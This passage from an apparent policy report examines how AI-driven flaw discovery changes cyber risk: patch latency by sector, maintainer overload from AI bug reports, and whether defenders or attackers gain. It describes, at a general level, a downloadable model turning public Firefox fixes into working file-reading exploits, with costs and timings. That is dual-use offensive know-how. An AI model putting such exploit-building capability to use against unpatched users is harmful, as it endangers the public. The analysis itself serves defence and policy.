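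Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems with a few highly connected hubs, assuming that AI had made vulnerability discovery eight times faster. The risk score, which weights each compromised system by its importance, was 0.66 when patching capacity doubled and 0.83 when segmentation (barriers between parts of the network) weakened the connections by 60%. With both, it was 0.62. The paper's abstract states that segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster patching in such networks, but these results show the opposite. The inputs are invented, so the results can't show which defence a real organisation should choose.

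Staff can also get worse at deciding what to patch when reports arrive faster than they can assess them. In Faghani's model, if reports arrive at twice the rate staff can handle and staff are moderately sensitive to overload, the quality of their decisions halves and the resulting exposure doubles. Urgent flaws wait behind harmless ones, so more discoveries can slow the patching of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. The formulas for a single flaw cannot account for this effect.

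Lohn and Jackson point out that the delays in their model may not be independent either. A flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch, or owners may patch faster once they hear of an exploit. Both would reduce the overlap between unpatched systems and working exploits. But attackers may turn to whatever owners patch most slowly, which would increase the overlap.

Better measurements could narrow some of these gaps. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) estimates an organisation's patching capacity from the dates on which it discovered and patched its vulnerabilities, which many organisations already record. Attackers' growth and departure rates are much harder to estimate because defenders don't detect every attack.

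## Which sectors are most exposed?

Schools and universities most clearly combine slow patching with many vulnerable systems exposed to the internet. Telecoms companies and state and local governments seem similar, though the evidence is thinner. Hospitals, utilities and manufacturers are harder to rank because different measures give conflicting results. Banks and other financial firms mostly patch faster than average, but a long outage at one could harm many people who aren't its customers.

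Four things determine a sector's risk: its patch latency, the number of its systems that attackers can reach from the internet, the profit attackers expect, and the harm to others when a service stops. Nobody has measured all four for the same organisations. They combine roughly as follows:

expected harm = exposed system-days × chance of a break-in per system-day × loss per break-in, including losses to others.

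Suppose a payment company has 1,000 exposed system-days a year and a retailer has 10,000, and the chance of a break-in is 1 in 100,000 per system-day for both. The retailer can expect ten times as many break-ins. But if a break-in costs society $500 million at the payment company and $5 million at the retailer, the expected harm is $5 million a year from the payment company and $500,000 from the retailer.

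### Patching speed and reachable systems

The broadest comparison is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which uses data on more than a million organisations from Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet and sells security ratings. In 2023, 35% of these organisations had at least one known exploited flaw visible from outside. The median time to fix one was 174 days, much longer than in Verizon's data. This may be partly because Bitsight also scans organisations that don't pay anyone to look for flaws. Its scans could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the KEV catalogue and generally miss equipment that isn't connected directly to the internet.

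Bitsight (2024) found that education and government had many exposed organisations and were slow to make repairs. Insurers, credit unions and engineering firms did well on both measures. Technology companies were among the most exposed but also the fastest to make repairs, with a median of 93 days. Healthcare was average on both measures.

Education also had an unusual concentration of servers with a 2012 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. Edwards takes this as a sign of neglected equipment. The government category combines national, state and local bodies. US federal agencies met CISA's patching deadlines more often than other organisations, so state and local governments probably caused much of the delay.

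*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's Ratings, 2026) covers a different group, about 9,500 organisations around the world that issue debt. Sivesind (2026) summarises its results in *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. In education and telecoms, often more than 60% of organisations had a visible flaw that attackers were known to have exploited. Software companies were also highly exposed, but fixed flaws quickly. Utilities, manufacturers and oil and gas companies had fewer visible flaws, but took longer to fix them.

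Some of these differences reflect organisations' size. Among the tenth of organisations with the most internet-facing systems, 78% had an old unpatched KEV flaw, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. If every system had the same independent chance of being vulnerable, an organisation with about 20 times as many systems would reach 78%, so the gap doesn't prove that large organisations patch worse. Edwards found that larger organisations were more likely to have a known exploited flaw but fixed such flaws faster. Universities and telecoms companies may therefore rank badly partly because they run so many systems.

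Other sources give conflicting rankings:

- Tenable looked at one exploited Cisco flaw from 2024. Education, energy and utilities, and transport took longest to fix it, and government took 116 days on average.
- Synack's *The 2026 State of Vulnerabilities Report* (2026) found that its public-sector clients had cut their repair time for critical flaws from 86 days to 52, while technology firms had slowed from 74 days to 98.
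- TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026) ranked healthcare as the slowest industry to patch in 2024, at 41.5 days on average.

Synack's results seem to contradict Bitsight's, which put technology far ahead of government. But many of the flaws Synack found in technology firms were types common in web applications that companies write themselves, so its figures partly measure how long it takes to write a fix rather than install one.

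TrendAI's result for healthcare is easier to reconcile with Bitsight's. TrendAI collects data from inside its customers' networks, where hospitals keep much of the equipment that Bitsight can't see. A hospital could look average from the internet and still have hundreds of old devices on its internal network. TrendAI's 41.5 days can't be compared with Bitsight's 174, because the two companies studied different flaws and organisations.

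### What attackers expect to gain

No source gives attackers' profit per victim by sector. Verizon puts the median ransom payment at $139,875 and says 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, but doesn't break down either figure by industry. The nearest substitute is the attackers' motive. Money was a motive in 99% of healthcare breaches with a known motive, 98% of those in finance, and 36% of those at utilities. Espionage was a motive in 71% of the utility breaches, some of which had more than one motive. The break-even calculation doesn't apply to espionage, so it is less useful for utilities than for hospitals.

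Verizon also reports that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 40% of breaches in public administration and 38% in manufacturing, but only 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. These shares apparently leave out breaches caused by staff mistakes and misuse. Some of the flaws were zero-days, as in Verizon's overall figure. In 2025, for example, a ransomware gang used a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite to attack more than 100 organisations, many of them in education.

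Incident counts by sector are a poor guide to attackers' preferences. Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises data or a system, and counts it as a breach only if someone obtains data without permission. Finance had the most incidents of any named industry (3,809) but ranked fifth for breaches (1,300). Manufacturing had the most breaches (2,713).

Reporting rules also affect these counts. In healthcare and education, 96% of recorded incidents were breaches, compared with 34% in finance. One likely reason is that schools and hospitals often have to report lost data but not failed attacks or short outages. Verizon warns that government bodies have to report more types of incident than most companies, and that few of its contributors supply data on them.

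Security companies' counts also depend on who their clients are. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) places 27.7% of its 2025 incidents in manufacturing and 27% in finance. The shares in Verizon's data are 11% and 12%. Neither source divides its counts by the number of organisations in each sector, so the shares don't show how likely an individual manufacturer or bank is to be attacked.

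Small firms suffer most ransomware attacks, but nearly all companies are small, so this doesn't mean each small firm runs a higher risk. Among victims whose size Verizon knew, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees. If 99.8% of all companies are that small, a large company is about 20 times as likely as a small one to be a victim.

### Harm to others

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover is the best-documented recent example of a cyberattack harming organisations other than its target. Verizon cites an estimated loss of £1.9 billion from a five-week interruption that affected about 5,000 organisations. The British government supported the company and its suppliers with loans. An attack on the brewer Asahi the same year stopped its factories in Japan and suspended shipments. Suppliers and customers depended on both companies' production, though few people would have called either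 company critical infrastructure.

Cancelled appointments are a better measure of an attack's harm to hospitals than money, but counts like the one made after WannaCry are scarce for later attacks. The data on electricity and water are even poorer. Verizon groups both as utilities, and its table doesn't include customers' losses.

Moody's Ratings (2024) rates sectors' cyber risk partly on their importance to the rest of the economy. It gave its highest risk level to eight sectors, with $4.7 trillion of rated debt. These differed from the sectors one level below mainly in their systemic importance. Telecoms had just moved into the top group, partly because its defences were weaker than those of other vital sectors. However, the ratings are written for lenders, so they may give little weight to harm that doesn't threaten debt repayment, such as delayed surgery.

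Financial firms patch relatively quickly but can still be harmed by attacks on others, so patching speed and harm need separate measures. Edwards found in *CISA KEV performance in the Financial Sector* that financial firms took about four months to fix known exploited flaws, 55 days less than the global median. They have good reasons to be quick, since thieves can steal money from them directly and they answer to regulators. But banks depend on each other to settle payments, and if a clearing system stops, even firms with fully patched computers can't pay their staff. The failure of a shared supplier can cause similar disruption, and third parties played a role in 34% of the financial breaches in Verizon's data.

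Financial firms also vary widely around the average. Capital markets firms, some of which run trading platforms, fixed half of their known exploited flaws within 45 days, yet had the highest exposure in the sector. US financial firms took about as long to fix these flaws as the average organisation worldwide, and European ones took longer. Financial firms were about 25% more likely than average to have exposed flaws in products from Ivanti, which makes VPN gateways.

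### Sector measures compared

In the next table, the figures for repair times and visible flaws come from Bitsight's 2023 scans unless another source is named. "Visible flaws" is the share of organisations with at least one known exploited flaw that a scanner can see from the internet. The figures on attackers come from Verizon and cover November 2024 to October 2025. The first is the share of breaches with a financial motive, and the second is the share in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability.

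| Sector | Repair time | Visible flaws | Attackers: financial motive; entry through a vulnerability | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Slow | Above average; often over 60% (Moody's Ratings, 2025) | 78%; 34% | No sector-wide figure |
| Government | Slow; 116 days for one flaw (Tenable, 2024) | Above average | 69%; 40% | No separate figure for local government |
| Telecoms | 29% of critical flaws fixed within 90 days (2021) | Often over 60% (Moody's Ratings, 2025) | Not listed separately | Highest risk group (Moody's Ratings, 2024) |
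| Healthcare | Average; slowest industry in TrendAI's data (2024) | Average | 99%; 20% | Estimated 19,494 appointments cancelled (WannaCry, England, 2017) |
| Utilities, including water | Slow (Moody's Ratings, 2026) | Low (Moody's Ratings, 2026) | 36%; not given | No figure |
| Manufacturing | Slow (Moody's Ratings, 2026) | Low (Moody's Ratings, 2026) | 87%; 38% | £1.9 billion from one attack (UK, 2025) |
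| Finance | About 120 days | Mostly below average | 98%; 22% | No figure |
| Firms with under 1,000 employees | Slower than large firms | Lower than large firms | 100%; 26% | No figure |

The 2021 figure for telecoms also comes from Bitsight, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Telecoms was the slowest industry in that comparison, while law firms were the fastest, fixing 68% of critical flaws within 90 days.

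Education ranks worse than finance on repair time and visible flaws together in every source that covers both measures. Telecoms probably does too, but its repair data are five years old. Government ranked worse than finance in 2023, though Synack's figures suggest that some public bodies have since improved. The data don't support ranking healthcare, utilities and manufacturing against each other or against the other sectors. The sectors can't be fully ranked by harm because half of the last column is empty.

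TrendAI ranks industries on an overall risk index from 0 to 100. In 2025, mining scored worst, at 42.5, and insurance came tenth, at 38.8, a gap of only 3.7 points. The index also includes problems other than slow patching, such as unused accounts and risky cloud applications. Insurance can therefore be among TrendAI's ten riskiest industries and also among Bitsight's best at fixing known exploited flaws.

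### Why industrial and medical equipment gets patches late

Factories, power stations and hospitals run computers that control physical processes. A faulty patch on a machine that controls a furnace or monitors a patient can injure people, while one on an office laptop can make someone lose an afternoon's work. Owners of the more dangerous machines therefore have more reason to test a patch first and to keep an old version that works.

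Certification adds to the delay. TrendAI points out that hospitals often can't patch medical devices without regulatory approval or a risk to patient care. A scanner may run ordinary Windows, but the manufacturer tested and sold the scanner as a single product. Even if Microsoft releases a patch immediately, the hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to check it and release its own update. If the hospital installs Microsoft's patch without waiting, it may lose the manufacturer's support.

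When a plant runs continuously, its owner has few chances to install a patch. As Sivesind notes, a company can't simply reboot a refinery, so the patch has to wait for planned maintenance. If a plant stops for maintenance every six months, a patch released at a random time waits three months on average. If testing takes a month, the patch may miss the next stop and have to wait for the one after. Hiring more security staff would shorten the testing but not the interval between stops.

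Long service life is the third constraint. Industrial and medical machines can stay in use for decades, much longer than software makers usually support an operating system. After support ends, there is often no patch, so the owner has to replace an expensive machine that still works or find another way to protect it. Hospitals with Windows XP machines were in this position in 2017.

Many owners of equipment that is slow to patch have kept it off the internet. This is sensible, and it helps explain why utilities and manufacturers have fewer visible flaws. But isolation is becoming harder to maintain. According to TrendAI, mining companies are connecting old control systems that were never designed for the internet, along with sensors and autonomous vehicles at remote sites. If an owner can patch a connected machine only twice a year, the machine is exposed for months at a time.

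An outside scan also can't show whether an intruder who enters through an office computer could reach the machinery, so the low visible exposure of utilities and manufacturers is only partly reassuring.

### Do the slowest organisations lose most from cheaper attacks?

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate over AI and security pays too much attention to companies such as Google, which can invest heavily in defence. They are more worried about trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems, few security staff and slow updates. Their argument has four steps:

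1. There have always been more vulnerable organisations than attackers could handle, because attacks needed skilled people at almost every stage.
2. Many organisations therefore spent little on security and were seldom punished for it. For some, this may have been a rational choice.
3. AI replaces some of the attackers' labour, so attacks on these organisations become worthwhile. It also produces exploits sooner, so that even matching today's best defenders would no longer be enough.
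4. Trailing-edge organisations will probably not respond until they have suffered serious damage, and much of the cost will fall on their customers and the public.

Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey as evidence of weak defences. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in security during the previous year. The 32% figure probably overstates the problem, because a small firm whose laptops and cloud services update automatically may patch within days without a written policy.

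The exposure model from the previous section supports the claim that slow patchers lose most in absolute terms. Suppose exploits arrive on day 1 instead of day 30, and attackers use three times as many flaws. For each system and each flaw that attackers used before the change, an organisation with a median patching time of 200 days has about 600 more days of exposure, compared with about 67 more for one with a median of 18 days. But the faster organisation's exposure grows more in proportion, increasing about ninefold while the slower one's roughly triples.

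The model also supports the claim about today's best defenders. Four days after a patch is released, the organisation with the 18-day median would have about 86% of its systems unpatched, compared with 99% for the slower organisation. Patching ten times faster would therefore give little protection from a campaign like the one against PaperCut.

The sector data fit the argument less well. Education matches the description of a trailing-edge sector, and almost half of the servers in the PaperCut campaign belonged to it. But attackers were already targeting education before AI made exploits cheap. Verizon recorded 1,252 breaches there in the year to October 2025, and ransomware appeared in 65% of those that involved malware. Small firms, too, already made up most ransomware victims of known size. For both groups, cheaper attacks would add to an existing problem.

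Weak defences also don't always mean high exposure. Small firms have few systems on the internet, and in TrendAI's data those with up to 100 employees had the lowest risk score of any size group, 32.4. Companies with 5,001 to 10,000 employees had the highest, 41.5. TrendAI suggests that their networks are almost as complex as the largest firms' but their security teams are less mature. A medium-sized hospital group or university with thousands of systems and a small security team may therefore be more exposed to cheap exploits than a corner shop with almost no security.

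Sector averages can't show whether break-ins are rising faster among slow patchers, because every sector includes some slow patchers. In Japan, for example, Moody's Ratings found old unpatched flaws at 85% of non-financial companies and 41% of financial ones. A proper test would follow the same organisations over several years and compare the growth in break-ins between slow and fast patchers of similar size. Verizon's figures don't allow this test, because they don't link an organisation's breaches to its patching speed.

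## Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

Defenders do not yet gain as much from AI as attackers, except where one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix itself. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find and patches somewhat cheaper to write. But people still have to check the reports and release the patches, and there is little evidence that AI has sped up installation. In the long run, defenders could gain more than attackers if developers find most flaws before release and owners replace or update old software.

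### Finding flaws

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed results. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI.

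Mozilla's system assigns a model to one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Earlier models that only read the code raised too many false alarms, but a model that can run tests can discard its wrong guesses. Some of the bugs the system found were 15 or 20 years old and had been missed by fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash.

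Mozilla rates bugs as high-severity mainly by how the browser fails and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. An attacker would normally have to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, so fixing the 180 high-severity bugs doesn't mean that 180 attacks were prevented. The models repeatedly tried one way of escaping the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, but failed because Mozilla had already blocked it with a design change. That change protected users from flaws that nobody had found yet.

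Other companies report similar increases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Attackers can use AI to search for flaws too, but defenders have some advantages at this stage. Pesoli and colleagues point out that developers have the complete build system, the test suite and the authority to release a fix. An outsider may have only the finished program.

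### Checking the reports

By May 2026, Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

The developers who maintain the projects generally rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws with both ratings, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

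Garrity also doubts the claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison doesn't settle the question, because withdrawn and duplicate findings made up only 9% of the 2,736 in the ledger, and maintainers had yet to confirm a fix for 2,096 others. Garrity will be right if many of those turn out to be false. In one small example, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong.

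Pesoli and colleagues' cost model shows why this checking matters. They calculate the cost of each flaw that maintainers accept as

cost per accepted flaw = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s).

The costs are G for generating candidate reports, V for validating them, R for preparing a patch with its tests and explanation, and T for the maintainers' work to review and release it. N is the number of reports, and s is the share that describe real vulnerabilities. AI has mainly reduced G.

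In an earlier Firefox project, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so s, the share accepted, was about 20%. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report took between half an hour and two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour. Validation would then have cost $5,600 to $56,000 in total, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They present this as an order-of-magnitude check, since nobody has published the actual hours.

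Suppose generating the reports cost $10,000, validation $20,000, and the patches and reviews another $20,000. The average cost for each of the 22 flaws would then be about $2,270. If the model were free, that average would fall by only 20%, to about $1,820.

Maintainers' time limits a small project more than money does, because the project can't quickly hire someone who understands its code. The next table assumes a team has 40 hours a week and checks every report before fixing anything. Checking a report takes two hours, and fixing a real flaw takes another five, or another two if the report includes a good, tested patch.

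| Reports per week | Share that are real | Hours of checking | Hours of fixing needed | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 20% | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 20% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 20 | 45 | 4 |
| 10, with tested patches | 90% | 20 | 18 | 9 |

Doubling the number of reports from 10 to 20 leaves the team no time to fix flaws. In practice, a team would leave some reports unread, including some that describe real flaws. More accurate reports help, but the team still can't fix everything unless the reports come with patches. Pesoli and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI tools by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

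### Writing the patch

AI systems can write many patches, at least when they have a test that shows whether the flaw is gone. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs containing planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

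Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) describes an AI agent that contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The agent can also rewrite code so that a whole type of flaw becomes much harder to exploit, as Mozilla did with its design change.

These figures are more than a year old, and newer models are more capable. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws, and that Mozilla has begun distributing updates.

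But writing the patch is often easier than assessing the report. curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. Good reports also rarely include a fix.

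Anthropic says the serious bugs that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only bugs that have a patch. If so, it leaves out the slowest cases, as does Verizon's 43-day median for installing patches. By May, 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported had a patch.

### Overloaded maintainers

Anthropic's later figures show patching falling further behind disclosure. The company's dashboard listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects and 97 patched on 22 May 2026, according to a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Between those dates, it disclosed about 150 flaws a week and recorded about 23 patches a week. The number of flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

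The 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw's details become public can't explain the November figures, though Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low number of patches in May. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and some reports were wrong. But even if all 245 findings withdrawn by September were among those 967, more than 700 would remain.

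The data have other problems. In September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic for releasing too few details for outsiders to check its results. Still, a very large number of patches would have to be missing from the data to close a gap of almost 4,500.

Maintainers describe the same overload. Some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, because they need time to design patches. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions hit the largest projects hardest and that those projects' maintainers now rank burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

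Better models can change the type of overload without reducing the work. Stenberg's project stopped paying for vulnerability reports in February 2026, after a flood of reports about functions and crashes that didn't exist. By September, better models had made invented reports rare, but there were more reports overall, and many described real bugs with no effect on security. Several people also ran the same tools and reported the same flaws.

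Some companies now check AI findings before they contact maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves the work of checking from volunteers to companies that can pay people to do it. But 99 reports is a small number compared with Anthropic's 5,087.

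Vulnerabilities are easier to patch when a company owns the code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source largely to these companies fixing their own code, without having to go through a volunteer. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, so they can't be compared directly with the 75 serious ones patched in open-source projects.

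### Releasing the patch

A finished patch can help attackers before it helps users, because open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the corrected code before releasing the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could exploit this delay with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. They report that the model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

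Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including the test environment and early experiments, so a first attack would cost a newcomer much more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that wasn't public, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome also cost about $100,000, but failed.

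Updating promptly could not have protected users, because the update did not exist yet. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so a fix that enters the public code at a random time waits an average of three and a half days for release, plus any time for testing. The model sometimes needed less time than that.

Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has responded by again keeping the tests for security fixes secret until the update is out, since a test can show an attacker how to trigger the flaw. Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, but hasn't announced when this will start. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside a web page's process and another to escape the sandbox. If the fixes for the two flaws are published in different weeks,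 the attacker can't learn of both from the code at once and has to find one without help.

When an open-source project maintains several versions, its developers usually fix a flaw in the main version first and then have to copy the fix to each older version still in use, which they sometimes forget to do. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that these omissions used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Maintainers can use the same search to complete their fixes, but an attacker who finds an omission first has a public description of a flaw that remains open in the released product.

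The traditional embargo also protects less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build exploits from the public clues that open-source developers leave while working on a secret flaw. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster. Overloaded projects will find that difficult.

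### Installing the patch

There is little evidence that AI has shortened the time customers take to install patches. Companies report how many flaws they found and how many patches they released, but rarely how soon customers installed them. Anthropic writes that patched software "is being rolled out much more quickly", but its examples are about the supply of patches, not their installation. One is a release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks with over five times as many patches as usual.

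Lohn and Jackson found that installing patches faster reduces exposure more than writing them faster. An AI agent could plausibly speed up installation by finding every machine that runs the affected program, installing the patch on a copy of the system and testing whether the organisation's own applications still work. This might save a lot of time where staff spend weeks on such tests, but it would help less in a factory that can't stop its machines until the next planned maintenance.

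In a staged update, an organisation or vendor patches a small group of machines and waits for problems before patching the rest. Rare faults are harder to detect with fewer machines, and AI can't easily remove that limit. Suppose a faulty patch breaks one machine in 1,000. A browser maker that updates 3,000 machines first has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a hospital with 300 similar machines has only a 26% chance even if it updates all of them. The browser maker can therefore find within hours a fault that the hospital might never see, which favours updates that vendors test and distribute themselves.

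Fixes also take much less work to install when they arrive together. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 167 fixes in one October release, 108 of them for high-severity flaws. Most users had to do little more than restart the browser. If the same number of flaws were spread across 100 products, an organisation would have at least 100 updates to test and schedule.

### Does defence win in the long run?

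The optimistic argument depends on programs having a limited number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use simple models to argue that when both sides invest more in finding vulnerabilities, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so defenders' fixes rarely affect the flaws attackers know about. Once both find nearly all the flaws, defenders have fixed nearly everything attackers could use.

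Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. Attackers then know of 1,000 × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders have missed. This number peaks at 250 when p is 50%, then falls to zero as p reaches 100%.

This calculation assumes that every user installs every patch at once. If only a share q of systems has each patch, and attackers can learn of a flaw from its patch, the average system has

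1,000 × [p × (1 − p) + p × (1 − q)]

flaws that attackers can use. The first part counts flaws that only attackers have found. The second counts flaws that defenders have patched but the system's owner hasn't. In Verizon's 2025 data on known exploited flaws, 65% of instances were closed after 28 days, and the curve levelled off at 91%.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All systems patched | 91% patched | 65% patched |
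|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99 | 125 |
| 50% | 250 | 295 | 425 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 | 405 |
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 350 |

If every system gets every patch, attackers eventually have no usable flaws left. If only 65% of systems get each patch, attackers end up with almost three times as many usable flaws as when both sides found only 10% of flaws. The table overstates the number of real attacks because attackers ignore most flaws, but it shows that finding every flaw isn't enough if many owners don't install the patches.

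Developers can avoid this problem by fixing flaws before they release the code. Users then have nothing to install, and attackers learn nothing useful from the fix about software already in use. Mozilla already checks new code changes for flaws. If developers add 100 flaws a year and catch 90 before release, only ten need a patch. Catching flaws before release is the best reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run.

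Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, makes a related argument in an April post that Nick R.J. quotes. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that only people could find, because an attacker could spend months looking for one while defenders had to protect everything. Holley had not seen any type of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. If machines can find all such flaws cheaply, months of searching no longer give an attacker a flaw that defenders don't know about.

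Firefox should be among the first places where flaws run out, but the figures so far don't show it. Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Firefox 150 fixed 316 internally found bugs, compared with 167 flaws from all sources in Firefox 159. The lower number doesn't establish a decline, because Mozilla has halved its release cycle and each version now covers less time. CVE counts are also hard to compare over time. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds, where it used to group many under one CVE number.

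The 81 additional flaws OpenAI found show that months of searching with Mythos Preview and other models had not found everything. If most of the 81 are in code written since April, the older flaws may be running out, but if most are years old, new models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

New code is also the main reason to doubt that the supply of flaws will shrink. Developers use AI to write software faster, and OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools increase the backlog of unfixed security problems and the work of updating components. If a company writes five times as much code and its checks catch 80% of the flaws instead of none, the same number of flaws reach users as before.

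Other objections concern software that already exists. Nobody will patch a product whose maker has closed or ended support, even if AI can find its flaws cheaply. These products often share components with supported ones, so a fix for a supported product can reveal a flaw that will never be fixed in the unsupported one. Smaller projects may also lack the money to scan their own code, while attackers only need to scan the projects that interest them.

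### Who gains, and when?

Cloud services have gained the most so far. The operator finds the flaw, fixes it and installs the fix on its own servers, so customers don't have to do anything. If the code is private, attackers also can't compare the old version with the new one. But cloud services also use open-source components, whose fixes are public.

Browsers come next, because they update automatically and their makers can afford the best models. They are most vulnerable in the few days between a fix becoming public and its release. Early access to restricted models gave Mozilla time to find deep flaws before attackers had similar tools, but that advantage may not last long. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 four months later, in August. Exploiting a published fix is easier than finding the original flaw, so that gap isn't evidence that attackers have caught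 up in finding flaws.

For software that customers must update themselves, the next few years look worse. AI is adding to the number of patches, each patch can lead to an exploit within days or hours, and organisations were already patching more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. If a company uses AI to fix 500 old flaws, its customers will be safer once they update. Until then, they may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws, especially if attackers would never have discovered them alone. Trailing-edge organisations will be in that position longest.

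| Type of software | Who installs the patch | Likely effect of AI on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | The operator | A gain already |
| Browsers | The vendor, automatically | A gain, apart from the days before release |
| Open-source components | Each product's maker, then often its customers | A loss while reports outnumber fixes |
| Business software on customers' own servers | Each customer | A loss until installation is much faster |
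| Unsupported equipment | Nobody | A loss until the owner replaces it |

Nobody can yet say when defenders as a whole will gain more from AI than attackers. The timing depends more on how long old software stays in use than on how quickly models improve. A browser maker can update most installed copies within weeks, but a hospital scanner or factory controller sold before AI checked its code may still be running in the 2040s.

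## Do shorter patching deadlines reduce harm?

Shorter deadlines should reduce harm if organisations meet them, but nobody has measured by how much. In the largest trial, CISA ordered US federal agencies on 10 June 2026 to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, instead of the usual two or three weeks. The full timetable takes effect only on 7 December 2026, so the trial has no results yet. In theory, cheap exploits strengthen the case for patching before anyone reports an attack. But hurried updates carry their own risks, and some system owners can't patch within three days.

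### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

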